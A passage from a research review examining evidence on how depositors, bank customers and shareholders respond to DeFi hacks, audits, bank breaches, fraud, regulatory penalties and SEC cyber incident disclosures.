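Matching compares each audited protocol with an unaudited one that is similar on the measured features. Across 1,425 such pairs, the difference in hacks was no longer statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the published figures, this result is compatible with anything from an 18 per cent cut in the odds of a hack to an increase of about 60 per cent, so it is far from proof that audits are useless. Matching also cannot correct for factors the researchers did not measure, such as developers' private knowledge that their code was weak.

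Instrumental-variable methods try to deal with those hidden differences by using an outside event that changed who got an audit but did not otherwise affect hacks. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a DeFi protocol had had an independent code audit. The share of protocols with an audit then rose by about 11 percentage points more among those governed by token-holder vote than among others. If audits prevented hacks, the protocols governed by vote should then have suffered fewer of them. The estimate showed no such effect, but it was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit.

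Landsman and colleagues use the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to estimate the effect of hiring a leading auditor. Developers with public code repositories could use ChatGPT to check their own code, and they became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a leading auditor. Landsman and colleagues infer from the hacks that followed that a leading auditor lowers the risk of being hacked. They also describe losses as smaller, but that estimate is not statistically significant in the main analysis.

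It is hard to accept this inference's assumption that ChatGPT affected hacks only by changing who hired an auditor. The study would understate what leading auditors achieve if developers also used ChatGPT to find their own bugs, which would lower their risk directly, and overstate it if attackers used ChatGPT to search public code for weaknesses. The result also depends on a small group, since only about 7 per cent of protocols had a public repository at launch. The comparison between blockchains, based on how common voting by token holders was on each, also favours leading auditors, which makes the finding more credible. But when the researchers compared leading and lesser auditors among audited protocols, correcting only for the choice to have an audit, they found no such advantage.

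"Leading" here refers to market share. The study counts an auditor as top-tier if it was among the three that audited the most newly launched protocols over the previous six months. A firm may be popular because it is good or because it is well known, and the Twitter results suggest that being well known explains at least some of the popularity.

The evidence that bounty programmes reduce hacks is weaker than it first appears. In almost 100,000 monthly observations of protocols, Landsman and colleagues found fewer hacks and smaller losses once a protocol had a bounty programme. But nearly 80 per cent of hacks happen within six months of launch, and most protocols that adopt a bounty do so after launch. A protocol that starts a bounty in its eighth month has already passed its most dangerous period, and the paper's reported controls do not include the protocol's age. The estimate that uses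 ChatGPT as an external shock is also implausibly large. It implies that a bounty lowers the chance of a hack by 28 percentage points, when only about 4 per cent of protocols suffer a hack in their first six months.

Bounties may well work, since they cover the live system and pay for results, but the size of the benefit is unknown. For a depositor choosing between protocols, the timing of hacks may be the study's most practical finding, because a protocol that has held large deposits for a year without trouble has passed a test that no pre-launch audit can reproduce.

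### What developers and auditors do after a breach

Developers behave as though audits matter to someone. Landsman and colleagues studied 1,179 larger protocols and found that the odds of moving from a lesser auditor to a leading one were about 3.6 times as high if the protocol had been hacked, and the odds of moving from no auditor to a leading one were almost five times as high. Hacked protocols that already had a leading auditor were no more likely than usual to change. After a breach, the chance that a protocol would start a bounty programme within six months also rose by 15 to 20 percentage points, from about 10 per cent.

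After six of the biggest DeFi thefts, which together cost about $2.2 billion, protocols that used oracles and had not yet launched became 5.1 percentage points more likely to hire a leading auditor and 5.0 points less likely to hire a lesser one. The two changes almost cancel out, so developers were switching to better-known firms rather than buying more audits. The shift took about four months to appear.

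A developer might upgrade either to find the remaining bugs or to reassure depositors, and the figures can't separate these motives or show whether depositors noticed. A hacked protocol could hire the best auditor available, fix everything the auditor finds and still have no deposits.

An auditor lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months of a breach at a protocol it had audited, or around a fifth of a leading firm's average share, but there was no significant loss at six or twelve months. The analysis covers only six auditors, too few for the usual significance tests to be reliable. The short duration of the loss matters because no public body inspects smart contract auditors the way regulators inspect the auditors of listed companies. If customers forget a breach within half a year, reputation gives auditors little reason to be careful.

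The analysis of the PolyNetwork theft is the closest this research comes to studying post-incident investigation. Landsman and colleagues followed the market shares of three security firms, all of which had audited PolyNetwork before its launch.

| Auditor | Response | Share of newly launched protocols |
|---|---|---|
| CertiK | Detailed technical analysis within 48 hours | Fell from about 35 to 25 per cent, then recovered |
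| PeckShield | Live tracking of the stolen money on Twitter | Fell, recovered briefly, then settled at 5 to 10 per cent |
| Hacken | Private reassurance of clients and internal reviews | Fell from 15–20 per cent to below 5 per cent |

CertiK's analysis was good enough that even the hacker credited the firm with uncovering important details. The analysis may have helped CertiK recover, although the firm's larger size or better sales team could also explain the recovery. But CertiK was explaining the failure of a system it had reviewed. A firm that audited the code before the hack is independent of the operator but still has an interest in how people explain the failure. It may prefer, for example, to describe the attack as unusually sophisticated. Someone other than the original auditor should write the post-incident audit if it is to be fully independent.

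Market share here means the share of new protocols whose developers chose each firm, so the customers CertiK won back were developers. Nobody measured whether its report brought depositors back to PolyNetwork.

### Depositors do notice who the auditor was

There is some evidence on depositors from protocols that had not been hacked. Knechel and colleagues examined total value locked (TVL) in the week after each of 28 breaches of at least $1 million between 2020 and mid-2022, both at the hacked protocol and at other protocols that had recently used the same auditor. If depositors treat an auditor's approval as information, a breach at one client should make them more nervous about the auditor's other clients.

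Over seven days, TVL at the auditor's other recent clients fell by roughly 4 to 9 per cent, depending on the method, and by about 3 to 6 percentage points more than at protocols that had used a different auditor. The result held across different window lengths and several ways of handling extreme values. Mentions of the auditor on Twitter rose by about 30 per cent over the same period, although that increase is only weakly significant.

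The prices of the other clients' own tokens did not clearly change, which makes it more likely that depositors withdrew money. This evidence is not conclusive, because people often deposit other tokens, such as ether, whose prices move separately.

The main weakness of *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace* is that an auditor's clients may also run on the same blockchain or use similar code, so depositors who leave after a hack may be responding to a shared technical risk. The researchers still found the effect after balancing the groups on age, size and an outside quality rating, but those measures do not capture similarities in the code. Even so, the paper provides the best evidence that depositors, and not only developers, pay attention to auditors. It shows that an auditor can cause its clients to lose some deposits within a week. This does not settle whether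 an auditor can also restore deposits, because people may need much less evidence to leave than to return.

### The study that nobody has done

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a post-incident audit on users, in DeFi or anywhere else.

Bourveau and colleagues come closest to answering this question. In the published version of their paper, they separated projects that had already been attacked from those that had not. When an audit came out, tokens of projects without an attack gained more than the average. For attacked projects, the average gain could not be distinguished from zero. The researchers suggest that an attack may destroy so much trust that even an independent audit cannot restore it, but they add that the group of attacked projects may have been too small to show an effect.

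There are other reasons to be cautious about that comparison. The audits were reviews of code, possibly of a new version, and a clean review of new code does not explain what happened to the old deposits. The outcome measured was the token price over a few days, but a depositor might wait months before returning. Investors may also have expected an audit after the hack, in which case the price may already have reflected it.

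A better study could start with existing data. Researchers would list every protocol that survived a hack above a certain size and record separate dates for the theft, the operator's post-mortem, any compensation, the code repair and the publication of an outside audit. They would measure deposits in quantities of each token, excluding refunds, and track which accounts came back. They could then compare protocols whose audit had just been published with similar protocols whose audit was still in progress. Operators in both groups would have chosen to commission an audit, which removes the most obvious difference between the groups.

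The trouble is that there are few large hacks and their consequences vary enormously. Among Knechel and colleagues' 28 breaches, the change in TVL after one week ranged from a fall of 95 per cent to a rise of 15 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points. Suppose that recovery after an audit varies just as much, and that a study has 30 protocols with an audit and 30 without. The smallest effect that it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about

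2.8 × 37 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 27 percentage points

An audit that brought back a tenth of all deposits would be well worth its price, and this study would probably miss it.

An experiment on individual depositors would be far more sensitive. After a hack, the operator or a wallet company could randomly assign former depositors to three groups. The first would receive no message, the second would receive a short explanation from the operator of the incident and the repairs, and the third would receive the same explanation from an independent auditor who had confirmed it. Since the second and third groups would receive identical facts, the difference in their return rates would measure the value of independence. With 10,000 accounts per group and a tenth of depositors returning anyway, the experiment could detect a difference of just over one percentage point.

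The experiment would also have limits. Depositors talk to each other, so people in the first group might hear about the audit from people in the last. One person can hold several accounts and receive different messages. The result would apply only to that protocol until someone repeated the experiment at others, preferably after incidents of different sizes and with different levels of compensation.

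The experiment should test whether depositors return to protocols with favourable audit findings and avoid those with unfavourable ones. An honest auditor will sometimes conclude that the operator has not fixed the problem, and a good report would then keep people away, so not every returning depositor should count as a success. If deposits rose equally in both groups, users would be responding to the existence of an audit rather than its findings.

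## How do bank depositors react to data breaches and bad regulatory news?

Most bank customers leave their money where it is after a data breach. News that the bank may fail has a much larger effect, mainly on people whose balances exceed what deposit insurance would repay. In the United States, a government agency called the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank.

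Bank accounts are private, unlike DeFi deposits, but a few research teams have obtained records of individual accounts from banks or regulators. These records show how long each customer has been with the bank, whether they also borrow from it and whether insurance covers their balance, details that blockchain data lacks.

### Deposits after a data breach

Some insured depositors withdraw money after a data breach, even though a breach seldom costs them anything. Emily Wang and Isarin Durongkadej studied years of US banks' financial reports around breach announcements. According to Elon University's *Elon research examines the financial fallout of bank data breaches*, they found that insured deposits often dip in the quarter when a breach becomes public. Brokered deposits, which are large sums that banks raise through intermediaries, also tend to fall, apparently about a year later. Banks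 may then lend more, possibly to make up for the lost deposits. The university's summary does not give the size of these changes.

Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas estimate a large effect on deposits in *Cyberattacks on Small Banks and the Impact on Local Banking Markets*. They studied 16 US banks with assets of up to $10 billion that outsiders had hacked between 2005 and 2017. They compared these banks' branches with branches of similar-sized banks in the same counties, from three years before each attack to three years after it. Deposits grew in both groups, but by about 22 percentage points less at the hacked banks. For example, if deposits at a comparable branch rose from $50 million to $65 million, those at a hacked bank's branch would have risen from $50 million to only about $54 million. The hacked banks also lost about 1 percentage point of market share in each county, from an average of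 7.2 per cent.

Some checks support the comparison. Deposits in the two groups had followed similar trends before the attacks, and the researchers found no effect when they pretended that each attack had happened seven years earlier. They also found no reaction to 21 breaches of other kinds, such as lost laptops, accidental disclosures and insider fraud. These are usually smaller lapses, and depositors may have seen them that way.

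But 16 banks is a small sample, even if they have many branches, and the trouble at a few of the larger ones could explain much of the result. The IMF's *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability* (2024) describes the outflows from smaller US banks after cyberattacks as modest and somewhat persistent, and reports no significant "cyber runs" by then. The two accounts are compatible if hacked banks lost few existing customers but attracted fewer new ones for years. Branch totals don't show how much of the effect came from customers leaving and how much from fewer joining.

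The deposit growth that the hacked small banks lost went to branches of large banks, especially those with an excellent reputation among customers, rather than to other small banks. Gogolin and colleagues suggest that depositors considered large banks safer. The hacked banks raised their deposit rates, so they were probably paying to keep deposits. The reaction was stronger among depositors who were likely to know less about cyber risk. Some may have overestimated the danger to their savings, or not known what the bank would do to put things right.

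People can also respond by using a service less. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* examines several breaches in India. After one at a food delivery platform, digital payments fell by 9 per cent relative to cash payments, but the gap disappeared within three months. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects. The researchers conclude that customers valued convenience more than they feared for the security of their payments.

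### Customers who find a fraudulent charge

An unfamiliar debit on a customer's own account is harder to ignore than the announcement of a breach, which the customer can easily miss or assume affected someone else. *Security, Fraudulent transactions and Customer Loyalty* (Somanchi and Telang, 2016) used the records of about 500,000 customers of a large US bank between late 2008 and 2013. About 20,000 had reported a charge that the bank accepted as unauthorised but could not trace to anyone. The researchers matched each of these victims with three customers who had similar balances, activity and time with the bank but had not experienced fraud.

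| What happened | Customers | Closed all accounts within six months |
|---|---|---|
| No fraud (matched customers) | 59,764 | 3.8% |
| Unauthorised charge, culprit unknown, bank refunded it | 20,104 | 6.7% |
| Charge traced to a merchant, who refunded it | 3,034 | 5.7% |
| Customer withdrew the complaint | 1,210 | 5.5% |
| Bank rejected the complaint and paid nothing | 1,962 | 13.1% |

Somanchi and Telang found that victims of an untraced fraud were about 3 percentage points more likely to leave the bank than matched customers, although the bank refunded them within ten days. When they compared recent victims with customers defrauded longer ago, the difference was 1 point. In both comparisons, more than nine in ten victims stayed. Most of the losses were small. *How Fraud Victims 'Punish' Their Banks* (McNeil, 2017) reports an average loss of about $125 and says customers who lost more than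 $500 were more likely to leave.

The customers whose complaints the bank rejected left at by far the highest rate, 13.1 per cent. They bore the loss themselves, but they had also just been in a dispute with their bank, so this figure does not isolate the effect of losing money.

Somanchi and Telang suspected that customers leave after fraud partly because nobody can tell them who took the money or whether it will happen again. Somanchi, Kanuri and Telang (2025) examined this in *Mitigating Churn After Online Financial Fraud*, using data from a US bank and an experiment. Compared with customers who had not been defrauded, victims were 41 per cent more likely to leave when the bank could not name a culprit and 62 per cent less likely to leave when it could. If 3.8 per cent of customers would normally leave, these figures correspond to about 5.4 and 1.4 per cent. The second estimate is imprecise,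 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 31 to a 94 per cent reduction.

*Banks that identify fraudsters increase loyalty, retain more defrauded customers than others* (Roddel, 2025) reports that the gain from a solved case lasted longer than the damage from an unsolved one, which faded.

This is the closest evidence in banking that an explanation can win customers back after an incident, but the 2016 data seem to conflict with it. The bank identified the culprit in only about 13 per cent of cases, according to Cobb County Courier's *Customers can become more loyal if their banks solve fraud cases*. Charges traced to a merchant also made up about 13 per cent of refunded cases in the 2016 data, so the two groups probably overlap. Yet the customers with those charges left more often than customers without a fraud. The two papers also disagree about long-standing customers, who reacted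 more strongly to fraud in the first and were more forgiving in the second. Differences in definitions or statistical methods may explain the reversals, but the loyalty gain needs confirmation at another bank.

If naming the culprit does keep customers, that supports giving victims a specific explanation. It does not show that the explanation has to come from an independent party, because the bank itself named the culprit.

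### Two runs on one Indian bank

News about solvency (whether a bank's assets are worth more than it owes) gives depositors a stronger reason to leave. *A Tale of Two Runs* (Iyer, Puri and Ryan, 2016) uses every depositor's transactions at an Indian cooperative bank that had two runs eight years apart.

The first run began when another bank in the same city failed because of fraud. The surviving bank was solidly solvent and had no important links to the failed one, and the run ended within days. The second run came in early 2009, after India's central bank had audited the bank, found a build-up of bad loans and concluded that its net worth was negative. The central bank kept this finding confidential for several months, until it announced severe restrictions on the bank's activities.

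A large run followed the announcement. Uninsured depositors were far more likely to run than insured ones, and the gap was much wider than in the first run. Still, about 20 per cent of insured deposits also left the bank. Insured depositors had good reason to withdraw, because Indian insurance covered only 100,000 rupees, then about $2,000, and paid out slowly. While the central bank decided what to do with a failing bank, depositors could usually make only one withdrawal, of up to 1,000 rupees, or about $20. A family could therefore be left without money for rent while it waited for its guaranteed refund.

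Withdrawals had begun months earlier, at the time of the confidential audit. Bank staff took their money out first, followed closely by uninsured depositors and people with loans from the bank. Iyer and colleagues call this a "silent run". Because the audit and the public announcement were months apart, their effects are easier to separate than in most cases. The timing suggests that an audit can prompt withdrawals even when nobody publishes the findings, though staff may have known about the bad loans independently of the audit.

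### Uninsured money leaves and insured money arrives

Insured depositors in the US have little to fear from a bank failure, because if a bank closes on a Friday, they can get their insured money by the following Monday. *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2018) shows how this affects depositor discipline by reconstructing the daily balance of every account at a US bank with about $2 billion in assets, from 2006 until it failed.

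About a year before the failure, the bank's regulator publicly ordered it to correct many problems, including too little capital and poor oversight by its board. The local press reported the order within a couple of business days. Uninsured depositors were much more likely than insured ones to withdraw, and when they did, they usually took out a large share of the insured part of their money as well. A bank may therefore be wrong to count the insured part of a big account as safe funding.

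More surprisingly, the bank replaced about a third of its deposits during its last year, and about half of the new money arrived in the final 90 days, after public reports had shown that the bank was critically short of capital. The bank offered above-market interest through websites that list deposit rates. Most of the new depositors were small financial institutions elsewhere in the country that had never dealt with the bank. They collected the extra interest and kept their deposits just under the insurance limit, so the FDIC bore the risk.

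These depositors had probably understood the bad news, but it gave them no reason to stay away. Martin and colleagues found the same shift at more than 2,000 other banks that faced similar regulatory action, where deposits between $100,000 and $250,000 grew and term deposits above the insurance limit shrank. They argue that depositors exert very little discipline on a bank that can replace lost deposits so easily. The insurance fund still bears losses when such banks fail, and the nearly 500 American bank failures between 2008 and 2013 cost it about $73 billion.

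A bank's total deposits can hide how depositors react to a regulator's order. If a bank loses $300 million of uninsured deposits and attracts $280 million of insured deposits, its published total falls by only $20 million. An observer could conclude that depositors had ignored the order, even though those with money at risk had responded strongly.

### Who reads the accounts

Uninsured depositors can protect themselves only if they learn of a problem in time, but many seem inattentive. Silicon Valley Bank disclosed its losses in autumn 2022, but depositors did not run on the bank until March 2023.

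Brancaccio's *Do depositors monitor banks using accounting information?*, a preliminary Bocconi University paper hosted by the FDIC, directly measures depositors' attention to bank filings. It uses the US Securities and Exchange Commission's log of company filing downloads from 2003 to 2016. Brancaccio traced the internet addresses to their owners and counted downloads from home connections and non-financial companies as coming from depositors. By this measure, depositors were the largest group of readers, with about 30 per cent of bank filing downloads.

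Download counts suggest that a typical bank's filings receive little scrutiny. In 2016 the median bank's filings were downloaded only 74 times, counting all kinds of reader. The average was 1,072 because a few banks accounted for most of the downloads.

Downloads of a bank's annual and quarterly reports were associated with withdrawals only when the news was bad. In quarters when a bank's return on equity had fallen, more downloads were followed by a larger drop in uninsured deposits over the next six months. Brancaccio's estimate implies that, at a bank with $10 billion in assets, twice as many downloads was associated with an additional drop of about $18 million. In quarters when return on equity had risen, there was no clear link. This fits depositors' incentives, since they can lose money if the bank fails but earn nothing extra if it does well.

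Reading the reports may not have caused the $18 million difference. Worried depositors might download a report because they are already thinking of leaving, and some of the people downloading at home were surely shareholders or students. The pattern also reversed in early 2009, after the US government had stepped in to support the banks. More reading then went with more uninsured deposits, perhaps because people were checking the banks' finances before bringing their money back.

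### When depositors distrust the regulator

When a regulator publishes penalties, depositors may conclude that all banks are bad instead of moving from bad banks to better ones as the regulator hopes. In 2013 the Indian news site Cobrapost released videos of executives at three large banks explaining to an undercover journalist how to launder money. The central bank then examined every commercial bank in the country and published penalties against dozens of them.

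Abhiman Das, Tanmoy Majilla and Rimmy Tomy used records from individual branches to study how deposits changed after banks were penalised. BFI's *Banking on Trust* (2024), a research brief from the University of Chicago, reports that deposits at the penalised banks fell by 10 to 11 per cent over the following year, compared with banks that received no penalty. Deposits also fell at nearby branches of unpenalised banks, by a further 0.35 to 1.58 per cent with each halving of the distance to a penalised bank's branch. A branch 1 kilometre away would therefore have lost roughly 1 to 5 per cent more than one 8 kilometres away.

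The 10 to 11 per cent gap probably understates how much the penalised banks lost, because the unpenalised banks lost deposits too. The videos, which came out in the same year, may have caused part of the loss, although only three banks appeared in them.

The withdrawals were larger in states where surveys had found less trust in public institutions such as banks and courts. Most of the money seems to have left the banking system, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Are Big Bank Penalties Good or Bad for the Financial System?* (2024). Some went to small regional banks, where the staff tend to come from the area and speak the local language. Little of it went to the big state-owned banks, even though the government implicitly backed them. Those banks had received slightly more than half of the total penalties, so they can't have looked like an obviously safe choice.

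Trust therefore affects both whether depositors believe the regulator's bad news about one bank and whether they believe its implied good news about the others. The Indian depositors appear to have believed the bad news but doubted that the other banks were any better. Das, Majilla and Tomy found that people trusted institutions more where they had better access to information and better local services, but a bank regulator can do little about either.

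### Ties to the bank

The account-level studies also show how a depositor's relationship with the bank affects their decision.

| Depositor | Response to bad news | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has a loan from the bank | Less likely than others to run when the bank was sound, more likely when it was insolvent | India |
| Works at the bank | More likely to run when the bank was insolvent than when it was sound | India |
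| Has held the account for a long time | Less likely to leave, whatever the bank's condition | India and US |
| Makes frequent transactions | More likely to leave, whatever the bank's condition | India |
| Is more educated, wealthier or more financially literate | More likely to leave the insolvent bank | India |
| Receives a salary into the account | Less likely to leave | US |

Borrowers and staff behaved as though they knew the bank's true condition. Iyer and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared how the same depositors behaved in both runs, which makes it unlikely that borrowers are simply calmer or more nervous than everyone else. The researchers think borrowers and staff learn about the bank from loan officers, other employees and each other. Depositors were also more likely to run if someone in their network had already done so.

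Long-standing customers' loyalty helps a sound bank survive a panic, but they also stayed with an insolvent bank when it made sense to leave. They may have stayed out of habit as well as trust. In America, people whose wages were paid directly into their accounts were also more likely to stay, and moving such an account is inconvenient.

Whether customers leave a bank also depends on whether they have a better place to put their money. In the 2016 fraud study, customers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the bank had a large market share, were less likely to close their accounts than those elsewhere. Somanchi and Telang also point out that a fraud victim may believe, perhaps correctly, that other banks are no more secure. American depositors who left a hacked small bank could move to a large one in the same county, while many of the Indian depositors apparently thought no bank was safe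 and chose cash.

### Can disclosure start a harmful run?

The main objection to publishing bad news about a bank is that a run can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $20 million in cash and $85 million in loans, so it is solvent by $5 million. After alarming news, depositors withdraw $60 million in a week. The bank uses up its cash and must sell loans to raise the other $40 million. If a quick sale brings only 80 cents on the dollar, it has to sell loans worth $50 million. It then has $35 million in loans and still owes depositors $40 million. The run has made the bank insolvent, so the depositors who panicked were right to withdraw their money.

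Such a run can now happen very fast. Ahmed and King note that depositors withdrew more than 25 per cent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits on 9 March 2023 alone, compared with about 20 per cent in the German crisis of 1931, when there was no deposit insurance. According to PCBB's *What the FDIC’s New Deposit Run Study Reveals for CFIs* (2026), the FDIC's study of the 2023 runs found that digital banking and large uninsured deposits speed up withdrawals.

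The damage can also reach people who never had an account at the bank. After the Indian penalties, nearby banks that had not been penalised lent less. Satellites also measured less light at night in the towns and villages most exposed to the penalised banks. Economists use night-time light as a sign of economic activity.

But not every run is harmful. When a bank is insolvent, withdrawals can stop it from losing more money, and the threat of withdrawals gives managers a reason to be careful. The second run on the Indian cooperative bank was of this kind, but the first was not. It began without any disclosure by a regulator, when depositors saw another bank fail and could not tell whether theirs was next. Iyer and colleagues conclude that better supervision and disclosure would support depositor discipline, because depositors withdrew in large numbers from the insolvent bank only after the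 central bank gave a strong public signal.

During the months when the central bank kept its audit of the cooperative bank confidential, staff and well-connected depositors were withdrawing their money. Depositors who heard nothing stayed and faced the restrictions. Confidentiality may have delayed the larger run, but it also helped insiders withdraw before ordinary customers.

Regulators can reduce the danger without hiding bad news indefinitely. At the failed American bank, they issued the public order only after two confidential measures had not worked. Insurance is the stronger protection. Martin and colleagues found that even a temporary government guarantee reduced withdrawals, although depositors might have misunderstood or doubted it. A regulator that has to announce something frightening can therefore announce protection for depositors at the same time, though this gives them less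 reason to choose a safer bank in future.

The objection is much weaker for data breaches. Depositors in a failing bank, like those in Aave's ether pool, gain by leaving first. But a customer who leaves because hackers copied the bank's records doesn't make the remaining customers' data any less safe. A breach could still start a run if depositors took it as a sign that the bank was about to fail, or if an attack stopped them from reaching their money. Otherwise the bank may lose business slowly, as the hacked small banks did, and have time to respond.

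## How do investors react when companies must disclose cyber incidents?

Shareholders have more reason than most bank depositors to worry about a cyber incident, because no insurance scheme compensates them for a fall in the share price. Since December 2023, the US has required listed companies to announce serious incidents promptly. Share prices have fallen by about 3 per cent on average around these announcements, but this average comes from a few dozen companies, and the falls were concentrated among the small ones. A study of earlier incidents found a smaller average fall that could be due to chance.

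### What companies must disclose, and when

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires listed companies to announce certain major events on a public notice called Form 8-K. In 2023 it added a heading for "material" cybersecurity incidents, Item 1.05. Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, wrote in *Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2023) that the new rules would give investors "timely, consistent, and comparable information".

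A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. If it discovers an intrusion on Monday 2 March and concludes on Monday 16 March that the intrusion is material, it must file by Friday 20 March, 18 days after the discovery.

The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely impact on the company. If the company does not yet know some of this, it must say so there and amend the filing within four business days of finding out.

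A company may delay its filing only if the US Attorney General decides that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 and, in extraordinary national security cases, by a final 60. AT&T obtained two delays before it disclosed in July 2024 that hackers had stolen phone and text message records for nearly all of its customers. Smaller companies may find the procedure harder to use, since they have to contact the FBI or another agency and supply details while still dealing with the attack.

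That complaint comes from SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter in which five trade groups for banks and securities firms asked the SEC to abolish Item 1.05. The rule was still in use that summer. River Financial Corporation filed under it on 25 June 2026 and amended the filing three times over the next five weeks, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide to the form.

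### Who decides what is material

Under the US Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. The test has no numerical threshold, and a company applying it early in an incident has to forecast the incident's effects.

Say a company with an annual profit of $100 million suffers an attack that will certainly cost $3 million to repair. The attack could also drive away a customer worth $40 million. If executives put the chance of losing that customer at 10 per cent, the expected cost is

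$3 million + (0.10 × $40 million) = $7 million

If they put the chance at 2 per cent, the expected cost is $3.8 million. An accountant using the common rule of thumb of 5 per cent of profit would call the incident material in one case but not the other. Both forecasts might be defensible at the time, and nobody outside the company would know which one the executives had chosen.

Besides the financial impact, SEC staff also expect companies to consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations. These are even harder to forecast than repair costs.

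Another limitation of the materiality test is that it is based on what investors would want to know, so an incident can harm millions of users without meeting it. AT&T reported the theft of customers' phone records under Item 1.05 but said it had not yet determined whether the theft was reasonably likely to have a material impact on its finances. SEC staff questioned its use of that heading and rejected its argument that an incident could be material without any material impact to disclose. The theft could matter to customers whatever its effect on AT&T's profits.

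### How companies adapted

In the first few months of the rule, many companies filed quickly and then reported that the incident had not had a material impact. *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024), by the law firm Debevoise, counted 11 companies that had disclosed incidents by late March 2024 and found that they were filing before they could work out the financial effects. Over the first year, the median company filed 4.5 business days after it detected the incident, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). Nearly half filed within four business days of detection, although the rule's four-business-day deadline starts later, when a company decides the incident is material.

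Because companies disclosed quickly, some early filings were wrong or incomplete. One company blamed a foreign state for its attack and later amended its filing to blame a criminal group. V.F. Corporation filed on 15 December 2023, three days before the rule took effect, and said it did not yet know the incident's full scope. SEC staff asked it to describe all material impacts, such as those on its supplier relationships and reputation. V.F. amended the filing in January, adding detail about the incident but reporting no further material impacts.

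SEC staff intervened again on 21 May 2024 with Gerding's *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024). Gerding encouraged companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material and to disclose others under a different heading, such as Item 8.01, a voluntary category for "other events". He worried that investors would otherwise misjudge which incidents were serious. Companies followed the statement although it had no legal force.

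| Companies disclosing a cyber incident | Before the statement | After the statement, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Under Item 1.05, with a material impact in the first filing | 2 | 5 |
| Under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

Item 1.05 filings became more informative after the statement, as the share of companies identifying a material impact in their first filing rose from about one in eight to more than half. But most disclosures now came under Item 8.01, which has no deadline or required content for cyber incidents. Three companies used Item 8.01 first and Item 1.05 later. According to Debevoise's latest count, reported by compliancehub.wiki (2026), 29 companies had used Item 1.05 and 50 had used Item 8.01 by May 2026, including five that had used both. Few of the voluntary filings were followed by a finding that the incident was material.

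The trade groups take this shift as evidence that Item 1.05 is unnecessary, since companies disclose incidents without it. This argument is weak because Item 1.05 may be the reason a company files under Item 8.01, to protect itself in case the SEC later decides that the incident was material. Public companies disclosed 60 per cent more incidents in the first year of the rule, according to a law firm's review described in *Cyber Disclosure* (2024). More attacks could explain some of the increase, but the rule very likely contributed.

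### When the discloser controls the trigger

A company that decides for itself whether it must disclose has reasons both to over-report and to under-report. If it fears that the SEC will second-guess its decision, it may report trivial incidents, as many companies seem to have done in early 2024. It may also stay silent because disclosure can attract lawsuits. The trade groups add that insurers might use an early filing to deny a claim, and that criminals have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless they pay a ransom. The groups represent companies that would like to disclose less, but the pressures are real.

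Whether companies tend to stay silent or over-report probably depends on enforcement, which has been light. By May 2026 the SEC had not brought a case for a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* reports that the agency had also dropped its long-running case against the software company SolarWinds over earlier security disclosures, although lawyers still expected scrutiny.

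In an older case, the bank Flagstar took two weeks to correct a filing about a cyberattack. It announced the attack in January 2021 and said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer information. According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names, Social Security numbers and account balances. The bank paid a $3.5 million penalty in December 2024, without admitting or denying the findings.

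Researchers cannot count the incidents that companies wrongly judged immaterial and never disclosed, although they can count unnecessary filings. A fall in filings may therefore mean that there were fewer serious attacks, that companies judged materiality better, or that they left more material incidents undisclosed. Even the number of companies that have used Item 1.05 is uncertain. Debevoise had counted 29 by May 2026, but a study of share prices had already found 36 in the same public database by November 2025.

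The trade groups would prefer a trigger based on observed damage. US bank regulators already require banks to report, in confidence, any incident that causes actual harm and materially disrupts their operations, or is likely to disrupt them materially. Banks have less to predict under this rule, but they must still judge which disruptions are material. The theft of a million customers' records might not count, because it can happen without disrupting operations.

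### What happens to share prices

*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) is the most direct test of the rule and covers 54 Item 1.05 filings. Block compared each company's closing share price on the last trading day before the filing with its price five trading days after. Shares fell by an average of 3.07 per cent. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49 per cent on average, while those in larger companies rose by 0.43 per cent. Technology companies did no worse than others.

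A bigger fall at small companies makes sense, because an attack that costs $20 million destroys 4 per cent of the value of a $500 million company but only 0.01 per cent of the value of a $200 billion one. However, Block appears to have sorted companies by their market value at the time of data collection, often long after the filing. A company worth $2.2 billion that lost a fifth of its value after an attack would then count as small. Such cases would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

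*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, studies incidents that newswires reported between 2012 and 2022, before the rule existed.

| | Block | Maréchal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Filed under Item 1.05 | Reported by newswires |
| Average change in share price | −3.07% | −0.89% |
| Adjusted for market movements | No | Yes |
| Statistically significant | Yes | Not after corrections |

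At first the fall of 0.89 per cent looked highly statistically significant, as similar falls had in most earlier research. It implied a loss of about $277 billion in market value over the period. The result was no longer significant after Maréchal and colleagues accounted for two patterns in share prices. They move more erratically than usual after an incident, and those of different companies tend to move together.

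This second correction can make a large difference. If 50 companies' returns were unrelated, each would be a separate piece of evidence. But if they share even a small correlation of 0.05, the uncertainty about their average grows by a factor of

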